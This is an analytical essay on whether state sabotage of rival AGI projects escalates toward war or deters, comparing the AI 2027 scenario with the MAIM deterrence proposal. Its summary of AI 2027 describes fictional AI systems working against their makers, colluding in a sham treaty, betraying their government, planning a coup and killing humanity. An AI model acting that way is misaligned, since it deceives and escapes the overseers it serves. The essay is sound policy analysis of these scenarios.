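# Sabotage between states in the race to AGI: escalation risk or stabilizing deterrent

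## What is being compared, and the ideas needed to compare it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of it. A state that got there first might gain a large and perhaps lasting military advantage, so its rivals might try to stop it. One way is sabotage, the deliberate disruption of a rival state's AI project by covert interference, open cyberattack or physical ("kinetic") force. Theft and spying are not sabotage, because they take something from the project but leave it running.

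AGI scenarios and writing on deterrence treat sabotage in nearly opposite ways. AGI scenarios are dated, narrative forecasts of how AGI arrives and how companies and states react, and in them sabotage tends to make things worse. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, China steals a leading American model, and the US president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, the story's main Chinese developer. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, but both sides then move military forces around Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the same sort of cyberattack as part of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Under MAIM, attacks on data centres enforce a rule against seeking an AI monopoly, and they might never happen if every state believes in the rule.

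So the same act, one state's hackers disabling part of another state's data centre, looks like a step towards war in one account and like law enforcement in the other. The triggers also differ, since the president in *AI 2027* is retaliating for a theft, not enforcing a limit on how far China's project may go. Some of the disagreement may come from using the same name for two different acts.

### What there is to sabotage

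A frontier AI project trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. It needs buildings full of chips, a great deal of electricity, the model itself, and people who know how to make the next one.

Data centres are the obvious target. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database based on satellite images and building permits, the largest are filled with specialised chips, draw as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. One site may include several buildings, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* uses the rule of thumb that they are less than 10 km apart. Both the United States and China have such sites. James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished one that uses only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. Epoch AI cautions that one facility can run many workloads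 at once or serve several users, so a data centre is not the same as an AI project, and an attack aimed at one training run could also take down unrelated services.

An input's cost is a poor guide to how much it matters. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) put hardware at 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff at 29–49% and energy at only 2–6%. But a data centre can't run its chips without electricity, so losing the cheapest input may stop everything. Power needs have also grown fast. The same study estimated that Google's Gemini Ultra needed 35 megawatts, and Z.ai's site, once fully on, would have almost thirty times that.

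A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model runs on. The weights can fill terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that anyone with free access could easily copy them. This makes them tempting to steal and hard to destroy. A project that keeps copies in several places loses no finished models when one site shuts down, but it does lose capacity to train the next model and to run the current one at scale. Secretly spoiling a training run does a different kind of damage, because every copy of the resulting model is bad.

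A project also relies on research knowledge, which is held in people's heads and in code, so wrecking a building does not remove it. Recovery time is how long a project needs to get back to where it would have been without the attack. It therefore depends a good deal on which of these parts the attacker hits.

### Deterrence, and hitting first

The historian of strategy Freedman (2021) says, roughly, that one state deters another by convincing it that a particular move would do it more harm than good. There are two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the move likely to fail, as when a country stations enough troops on its border to beat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment leaves the move feasible but threatens a penalty for it, such as severe sanctions or nuclear escalation. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, writes in the same volume as Freedman that most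 of the classic studies find denial more reliable. A rival can see troops in its way, but it may doubt that a state would carry out a threatened punishment, because, as the strategist Thomas Schelling noted, there are threats a state would rather not fulfil.

Sabotage of an AI project looks more like denial than punishment, since the point is to make the rival's bid fail. It is an awkward form of denial, however, because it requires an attack. Troops on a border can stay where they are until someone crosses it, whereas a saboteur has to break something inside the rival's territory.

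Sabotage is also an attack that comes first, and the literature on war divides such attacks into preemptive and preventive ones. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, calls an attack preemptive when the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and would rather not wait. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. An attack is preventive when the danger is further off and the attacker would rather fight sooner than later, usually because the military balance is shifting against it. The classic case is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. International law accepts true preemption as self-defence, but usually not prevention.

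Sabotaging a rival's AI project would nearly always be preventive, because training a model is not an attack on anyone. The hard case is a project so close to a decisive lead that waiting means losing the chance to stop it. Some legal scholars have proposed that a state about to lose its ability to forestall a threat, as Israel arguably was before it struck Osirak, should be free to act even if the threat is not yet imminent, but this proposal had not won wide acceptance when *Striking First* was published. The study reduces the decision to how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack and how much better off the state would be if it struck first. With an AI project, both would be guesses. Leaders facing an uncertain threat and a small advantage from striking first have mostly turned to deterrence instead.

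A deterrent needs a red line, an action that a state declares or hints will trigger a response. Freedman thinks deterrence works best when the lines are unambiguous, have stood for a long time and protect vital interests. One candidate for AI is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

States also need some idea of what the response would be. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of responses from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues' example runs from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and kinetic attacks on data centres to general hostilities. In Freedman's account, escalation began in the 1950s as the tragic idea that any serious fighting between the superpowers, however limited at first, would soon get out of control and become total war. The ladder metaphor followed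 in the 1960s and was more hopeful, because people can stop on a rung. The same split appears in the dispute over AGI sabotage. *AI 2027* moves from a cyberattack to Taiwan within a paragraph, while under the MAIM proposal states would make the rungs clear enough that nobody mistakes one for another.

### Mutual assured destruction

MAIM takes its name, and much of its appeal, from nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). In the mid-1950s RAND analysts showed that a well-designed first strike on an opponent's nuclear weapons might leave it unable to retaliate. The remedy was a secure second strike, which required forces that could survive a first strike and still hit back. These came to be mainly missiles on submarines. Once both superpowers had such forces, neither could win a nuclear war. Defences good enough to stop the other side's missiles would have changed that, so the superpowers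 deliberately restricted them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven conditions that make MAD hold. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line. The victim can see it coming and knows who did it. The victim's own weapons survive and very probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not easily escape their owner's control. Both sides know all of this. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI sabotage has the same properties. Several of their doubts concern visibility (how well a state can tell what a rival's AI project is doing and how far it has got) and attribution (establishing that a failure was an attack, and who was behind it).

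The two threats also have different purposes. MAD deters the use of weapons that both sides already have, while MAIM would deter a state from acquiring a new capability. A state that loses a data centre to sabotage still has its missiles and hackers, and can retaliate with either.

### Two meanings of "stable"

Writers on both sides do not always mean the same thing by "stability". Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, found similar confusion in the nuclear debate, where "strategic stability" meant anything from a lack of reasons to fire first to general harmony among nations. The narrow sense includes crisis stability, where neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, where neither side gains by racing for more capability.

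Schelling worked out the logic of the crisis half in 1960. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, there may be an advantage in striking first. Both sides know this, and each knows the other knows it, so each may attack because it fears the other is about to. Schelling argued that when relations are already very bad, for whatever reason, this fear can be enough to start a war. He did not claim that most wars would start this way.

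A situation can have arms-race stability without crisis stability, or the reverse. Suppose two hostile states have ten missiles each, all on open launch pads, and a treaty with reliable inspectors forbids an eleventh. Neither side gains by racing, because the inspectors would catch the extra missile before it was any use, but in a crisis, whoever fires first can wipe out the other's ten. The reverse holds if the missiles are on submarines that nobody can find and there is no treaty. Neither side then has an immediate reason to strike first, but both may have plenty of reasons to spend money on hunting submarines and building more of their own.

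Acton would add that the two are the same problem on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike may fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, move missiles within months (as Khrushchev did to Cuba in 1962) or build new ones over years. On this view, the states with missiles on open pads would start an arms race as soon as the inspectors left.

The main promise of MAIM is that it would discourage racing. If rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance, a state gains little by making one, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that may postpone superintelligence. *AI 2027* depicts a crisis, with forces shifting around Taiwan. Both could be right. A world in which every large AI project is open to attack somewhat resembles the missiles on open pads, in that states gain little by racing but may decide in a crisis to attack before they are attacked. The comparison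 is imperfect because the victim of sabotage can still retaliate with everything else it has, which ought to make striking first less attractive.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling, describes a related tension in the Cold War: pursuing strategic stability could undermine efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and those efforts could undermine stability. While Schelling was developing the theory of stability, he was also working on how to use nuclear weapons to coerce an adversary, and he sent President Kennedy a paper on the subject during the Berlin crisis. MAIM combines coercion and stability, as states coerce each other into restraint and count on the result to be stable.

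### The threat and the act

Successful deterrence is hard to observe. Freedman points out that when nothing much changes, nobody can be sure the threat was the reason, since the other side may never have meant to move. Successful deterrence is also hard to show in a narrative forecast, which consists of events, because there is little to narrate if everybody is too afraid of the response to attack a data centre. So one would expect scenarios to be full of sabotage and deterrence papers to be full of threats even if their writers agreed completely about how states behave.

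Let *p* be the chance that the threat fails in a given crisis and the state carries it out, and let *c* be the chance that the sabotage then leads to war. The risk of war by this route is *p* × *c*. With invented values of 5% for *p* and 25% for *c*, that comes to 1.25%, or one crisis in eighty. The case for MAIM needs *p* × *c* to be smaller than *w*, the risk of war or a comparable disaster if nobody made the threat and the race went on. A scenario that follows one act of sabotage to its consequences is mostly about *c* and offers very little evidence on *p*, so someone could find every event in *AI 2027* realistic and still believe that *p* × *c* is smaller than *w*.

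The dispute remains even so, because MAIM is more than a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states will act to disable threatening projects, and they advise states to improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects so they can avoid kinetic ones. Wildeford and Delaney find it unclear whether the paper predicts this behaviour or recommends it. On the lower rungs of the ladder, threats and acts are harder to separate anyway. If states interfere with each other's projects quietly and often, *p* is close to one for that kind of sabotage, and the dispute depends almost entirely on *c*.

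Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, analyze an arrangement similar to MAIM that they call Threat of Sabotage. They think the threat alone could keep AI progress slow, and that actual sabotage may also occur. They call the arrangement's stability ambiguous and rate its risk of war as high, the same as for an American race for unilateral control and worse than for something like today's light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower than under either alternative. These ratings are two researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but they suggest that someone can distinguish the threat of sabotage from sabotage itself and still worry about war.

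It is unclear how much of the disagreement the distinction between threats and acts explains. It could explain most of it if scenario writers accept that a well-understood threat seldom fails. If they think it would fail often, because a rival misjudges what would trigger an attack or doubts that the threat would be carried out, then the two camps disagree about how states behave, and the distinction will not reconcile them.

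## Sabotage in narrative forecasts of AGI

*AI 2027* lays out a detailed sequence of acts with numbers attached, so readers can see what drives each decision. It has few examples of failed threats, because for most of the story no government makes any threats. The United States does not warn China that stealing a model will bring cyberattacks, and China does not tell the United States how far it may go.

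The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027". The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

### From a theft to a plan for strikes

The conflict starts over chips. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power ("compute"), much of it on older hardware, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts merging its companies' research into one effort under DeepCent and builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. More than half a year before any sabotage, some party members are talking about blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the West's advantage in chips.

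Chinese intelligence meanwhile plans to steal OpenBrain's best model. It expects to get only one chance, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. A monitoring system detects the transfer, and the theft is clearly a state operation. The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then 40% of China's AI compute is at Tianwan, on networks that are isolated from the outside and partitioned internally, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both sides move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent proceeds to run the stolen model.

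Fear of further attacks leads China to concentrate its compute. By August, it has 60% of its compute at Tianwan and excludes chips at poorly defended sites from the national effort. This concentration makes the compute harder to hack but presumably easier to bomb. The scenario does not explicitly mention the greater exposure to bombing, though a later note mentions the risk of a single point of failure.

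In August, both governments also grasp how fast AI is advancing. US companies together have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AI speeds up algorithmic research 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent.

Two months sounds like very little. But at a steady 25x, OpenBrain would cover in two months what researchers without AI would need about four years for, and DeepCent at 10x would take five months over the same ground. The gap therefore grows even if China makes no mistakes, and new American limits on chip exports make matters worse. (The multipliers apply only to algorithms, which the scenario credits with about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more compute.)

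Both governments draw up contingency plans. If the US lead is threatened, the White House could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, doves suggest another theft, and hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China would also like an arms control treaty, but its overtures fail because the US would rather widen its lead.

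In October a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, may be working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using it. Those who want to keep using it argue that a pause would give up the American lead unless the government either reached a last-minute treaty or sabotaged the Chinese project, and that sabotage would probably require kinetic strikes. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. Sabotage, which in February was revenge for a theft, is now discussed as a way to buy time for safety work.

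### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could soon use AI to bring down the Chinese government, and Chinese researchers have made a frightening case that the AIs are misaligned, meaning they have goals their makers did not intend. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The president refuses because America is winning.

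Under the MAIM proposal, a rival should sabotage the leader's project at exactly this point, but China does not. Part of the appeal of Agent-5, the next American system, is that it might make untraceable cyberattacks on China possible, but the story never shows one. The two countries instead spend 2028 arming themselves, as each side's AI persuades its generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal, but it is a sham, a compromise between two misaligned systems. The successor they design together kills humanity in 2030, while the treaty is in place and without a war or the bombing of a data centre.

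The slowdown ending contains far more sabotage. The committee votes 6–4 the other way, the government merges the leading American projects, and OpenBrain gives up its lead to build a model whose reasoning people can read. By December 2027 the two countries are evenly matched. Each tries to hack and sabotage the other, with partial success, but neither can break the deadlock. American attacks, together with the precautions they force on China, slow DeepCent by about 25%. By February 2028 the slowdown reaches 40%, so a year's worth of progress would take DeepCent 20 months. Chinese sabotage and OpenBrain's own precautions also slow OpenBrain, but by less.

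This is the closest the scenario comes to the world described in the MAIM proposal, and a note here refers readers to the report that proposed it. The sabotage doesn't make anyone more cautious. American companies' merged compute is now five times China's, and China fears it will soon be unable to catch up. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the available methods for checking that the other is honest.

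By February 2028 China is making vague threats of war, possibly nuclear war. The president chooses to race anyway, reasoning that China might not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can probably strike a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. This is the story's one clear case of a threat that fails to deter. The threat is also badly made, because China never specifies what would trigger a war.

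Nobody finds out whether China meant it. In July the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, and China's misaligned system secretly betrays its own government in the talks. Both countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only AIs that obey the treaty, and tensions ease. But the treaty does not save China's leaders, who were right to fear losing the race. In 2030 a bloodless coup that the AIs had planned for years brings down the Chinese Communist Party.

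### The causal chain and where it stops

The story implies a rough causal chain. A chip shortage leaves China behind, which makes theft attractive. The theft provokes a cyberattack, which achieves little because China has concentrated and hardened its compute. American planners therefore conclude that only physical force would work. By then, both militaries are on edge around Taiwan.

Each of these links is plausible. The story does not include the next link, from a strike on a data centre to a war, because nobody carries out a strike in either ending. The only sabotage campaign before the story splits raises tension but does not start a war, and it neither stops nor visibly delays DeepCent.

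Even the rise in tension is hard to attribute to sabotage. China's theft and the American retaliation both happen in February 2027, before the military moves. Party members had been discussing an invasion since the previous summer. Forces might have moved around Taiwan even if the president had not retaliated. The war scare in the slowdown ending is also hard to attribute to sabotage. Sabotage does add to China's lag, but the scenario explains the fear by America's advantage in compute, which would exist without any hacking.

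The attacks of February 2027 also do not test MAIM, because in them the leading state sabotages the lagging one, whereas MAIM is mainly about a lagging state disabling a leader's bid for dominance.

The events of November 2027 in the race ending are harder to reconcile with MAIM. The United States openly seeks dominance and China has run out of diplomatic options, yet China doesn't attack OpenBrain's data centres. Maybe the forecasters thought an attack would fail, since OpenBrain's compute is spread over campuses across the country and the US has no single target comparable to Tianwan. Or maybe they underestimated what a desperate government would do. The scenario doesn't explain China's restraint. This seems a larger gap than anything in the February episode, because the two camps disagree about whether a losing state would attack.

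### When the side that is losing considers a strike

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who turned the AI 2027 group's material into readable prose, compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. Suppose Russia has no nuclear weapons and learns that America will have them next year. Russia can give in or try something desperate to destroy the American programme. The leader is also tempted to use its advantage before the other side catches up.

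Alexander thinks that if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and everyone could see it coming, China might weigh accepting defeat against something dramatic, such as kinetic strikes on American data centres. In the best case, the same fear would lead to a deal. He does not put odds on either outcome, and he presents the argument as his own opinion, not necessarily the team's.

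Alexander's own example fits his argument poorly. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union, and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack while the monopoly lasted, but the government didn't attack. Alexander thinks the logic was sound and credits the restraint to Americans not being psychopaths. He may be right, but a forecast of what states will do has to include restraint, whatever its source. The parallel is also inexact, because von Neumann was urging the stronger side to attack, and the case that would matter most for AI is a strike by the weaker side.

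In September 2026 the idea of striking data centres appeared outside fiction. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Jacob Stokes, a national security adviser in the Obama years, had urged the United States to consider attacking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the proposal to the think tank CNAS and reports that the idea was widely criticised as reckless.

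Stokes's case is closer to the Pentagon's contingency plan in *AI 2027* than to Alexander's desperate laggard, because the state considering force fears being overtaken. In the scenario, officials privately ask for such a plan in August 2027. A think tank had published the idea eleven months earlier, which makes the planning in the story look less far-fetched, though asking for a plan is very different from ordering a strike.

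The same forecasters later wrote about sabotage very differently. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the world deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The phrase implies that each side could destroy the other's compute if the arrangement broke down.

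AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* depicts sabotage as one more step in a worsening race, also wants states to be able to carry it out. This brings the views of scenario writers and deterrence theorists closer together. In *AI 2027*, the attacks arise from a race without any agreement between the two sides. In the group's later scenario, states deliberately accept the risk of sabotage as part of a broader agreement that they can verify.

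It is unclear whether states could verify this bargain. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan requires declarations and hardware changes covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that it moves from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in roughly three years. The project acknowledges in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. Each country would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. If Friedman is right about the timetable, states could be exposed to attack before they could reliably verify the bargain meant to make that exposure safe.

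### How much weight a story can bear

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures and says that it aims for accuracy, not to recommend anything. It calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, as it is when the US military games out a war over Taiwan, because having to fill in the whole picture exposes connections that people would otherwise miss. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play a crisis, and on comments from over 100 readers.

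The hardened site at Tianwan is a good example of such a connection. The story shows how a defender that secures its data centres against hackers might leave its rival no option between doing nothing and using force. This point is useful to the debate whether or not the story's events happen in 2027.

A story is much less useful for judging how likely a crisis is. A long sequence of events can be improbable even when each step is likely. In a hypothetical six-step sequence where each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance of happening. A sabotage crisis could still be likely, because many other sequences could lead to one, but a single scenario doesn't show how many.

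Writing several scenarios doesn't solve this either. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, offers five, ranging from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can test their policies against very different futures. CFG picked them partly for variety, so an outcome that appears in one of the five isn't necessarily 20% likely. The two endings of *AI 2027* aren't a representative sample either. The forecasters reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and added the other because they wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

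AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward. Through 2026, the forecast could extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. The theft of Agent-2 and all the sabotage come later, and there is no similar trend from which to predict how a president would respond to a theft.

*AI 2027*'s technological predictions have been fairly accurate so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to around 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. But the 2025 chapters contain no thefts, cyberattacks or troop movements, so their accuracy is weak evidence about how governments will behave.

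### The forecasters' new dates

When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. An update in July 2025 pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

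The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

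Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. This is consistent with the earlier finding that progress was running behind, because that finding covered many measures and the new figure covers only how much AI speeds up its own development.

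The new estimate deserves some caution. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, and the group does not know why the model was wrong. METR published quickly and warned of possible errors, though it doubts that any would overturn the main conclusions.

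Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights, so the kind of theft that leads to cyberattacks in the story remains a serious possibility. Such a system would also make feasible an intelligence recursion, one of MAIM's proposed red lines. If the new dates are right, the United States and China could reach that line within about a year, which leaves very little time to agree on what would count as crossing it.

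## The argument that threatened sabotage keeps the peace

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China is about to lose permanently but does not attack OpenBrain's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a real government in that position would attack. They also think the leading government would expect the attack and hold back, so it might never be necessary.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The case in their March 2025 paper comes down to this:

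1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival, whether or not the rival can control it.
2. The state would rather disrupt the rival's project than accept that threat.
3. It is able to disrupt the project.
4. Leaders on both sides know all this.
5. Therefore no state bids for AI dominance, or a state that has started to bid gives up.

Other states have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or goes wrong. If the rival keeps control of its superintelligence, it might invent superweapons, such as missile defences that could cancel out other countries' nuclear weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put less weight on any one weapon than on speed. They argue that a country whose AI scientists far outclass everyone else's could field new weapons faster than others could answer them. If the rival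 loses control, it endangers everybody, including its own allies.

Promises of good behaviour would not help much. Russia, in Hendrycks and Khoja's example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that it is hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States once nobody could put pressure on it. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

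Frontier training is vulnerable to sabotage because it takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as lax and the supply chains for the best chips as fragile. The owners could fix some of this, but they would rather spend the time and effort on staying ahead.

The threat of sabotage produces restraint only if leaders understand the danger beforehand, because a government gives up a project when it expects to lose it. If leaders don't understand the danger of sabotage, the argument predicts a series of attacks instead.

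The proposal would leave most competition alone. In a podcast interview that month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks assumed that companies would move as fast as they could and that countries would keep competing over robots, chips and drones. But rivals would not tolerate an explosive jump in AI research. His example was a company with about 200 human researchers that suddenly runs 100,000 world-class AI researchers at 100 times human speed.

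### The ladder and its upkeep

The paper's escalation ladder starts with espionage and ends with general hostilities. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for having rungs in between. The target can back down at each one, and the attacker can find out whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, a mild attack can communicate it. Some sabotage may therefore happen even when the regime is working as they intend.

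To keep the regime stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the rungs of the escalation ladder and build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares the placement of data centres to "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, which means aiming at the other side's military bases instead of its population. He told his interviewer that kinetic strikes would be "pretty needless" anyway, since states have less hostile ways to disable a project. He and his colleagues also want states not to harden their projects against attack and to open them to inspection. They want states to keep advanced chips away from reckless actors, because a threat only works on someone who cares about the consequences.

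Inspection may be the hardest of these to start. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat.

The leading country would also make its own lead easier to take away by accepting these conditions. It would be unlikely to do that unless it already thought a bid for dominance was hopeless, so maintaining the conditions seems to depend on leading countries having first accepted much of the argument.

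The idea of bombing data centres to stop AI dates back to at least 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in *TIME* that countries agree to a moratorium on frontier AI and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The strikes would enforce that agreement. By contrast, Hendrycks and Khoja think a minimal form of MAIM could work without a new treaty, though the more stable forms would include verification.

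### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the situation states are already in by default, and advise them on how to preserve it. Delaney separates the description from the recommendation. Descriptive MAIM is a forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States, or whichever country leads, from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the view that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under that threat, and that people should try to bring this path about.

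Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay open to attack and everyone to understand the consequences, but they deny in an appendix that they advocate any attacks. A defender of the paper, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, admits that it could have been clearer on this point. According to the commenter, the paper's forecast is that large AI projects are exposed and rivals have reasons to exploit this, and its advice is to keep projects exposed even if future training needs fewer chips in one place.

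"Already" is too strong for some of this. Hendrycks said in the interview that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was considering such ideas. In other words, AI projects were vulnerable in March 2025, but states lacked the shared understanding that would turn that vulnerability into deterrence.

Delaney estimates the probability of this forecast, assuming the United States leads the race. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone has superintelligence. If China expects that, he gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the US will back down rather than risk a third world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

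These are one researcher's guesses, and the result depends a good deal on the definitions. The sabotage step requires attacks that work, so it would count as failed if the threat alone were enough and China never had to attack. The chance that the threat succeeds may therefore be higher than 25%.

Someone could accept the 25% and still think MAIM worth pursuing, or think MAIM likely and dread it. Delaney compares three futures: sabotage escalates to nuclear war, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and America races ahead alone. People who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some strikes and some risk of war, but people who worry more about a nuclear winter won't. Their preferences also depend on how much worse, if at all, they think a future shared with China would be than one that America dominates.

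### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has the weapon. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts" the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War peace relied on the futility of striking first, but under MAIM states would permanently threaten to do so.

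Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but think their critics draw the wrong lesson from it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which they call preemption, although prevention is the more usual term when no attack is imminent. Wildeford and Delaney had asked whether retaliation would be reliable and whether the victim would know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these questions apply to deterrence by retaliation. Under MAIM, they argue, a state sabotages a project because the project is dangerous, rather than in response to an attack, and the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it.

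MAIM's proponents also point out that mutual assured destruction has lasted despite considerable strain on its assumptions. They expect less of MAIM, which only has to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

The reply is right that MAIM doesn't need a second-strike force, but the victim of sabotage may well have one. A country that launches its missiles after a nuclear attack has already suffered most of what it feared, whereas a country that sabotages an AI project has to act while its cities are intact and its opponent can still destroy them. Its threat may therefore be harder to believe, even if the sabotage would work.

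### How much a lead in AI is worth

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a nuclear power's survival. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A country that used AGI to build an enormous economy or a much better army would still risk losing its cities if it attacked a nuclear power.

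To escape that limit, a country would need either a first strike that reliably disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance, and the defender could use decoys to make it harder. AI might make it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, but a colleague of Fearon's suggests that the United States, Russia and China could then move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered some other way.

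Hendrycks used some of the same examples in his interview, as breakthroughs that might destabilise the nuclear balance. He argued that anyone confident that superintelligence won't do this is betting that weapons research has few surprises left. Fearon answers that debate becomes pointless if AGI can do anything that physics allows. In that case, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. This is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it doesn't show that the breakthroughs won't happen.

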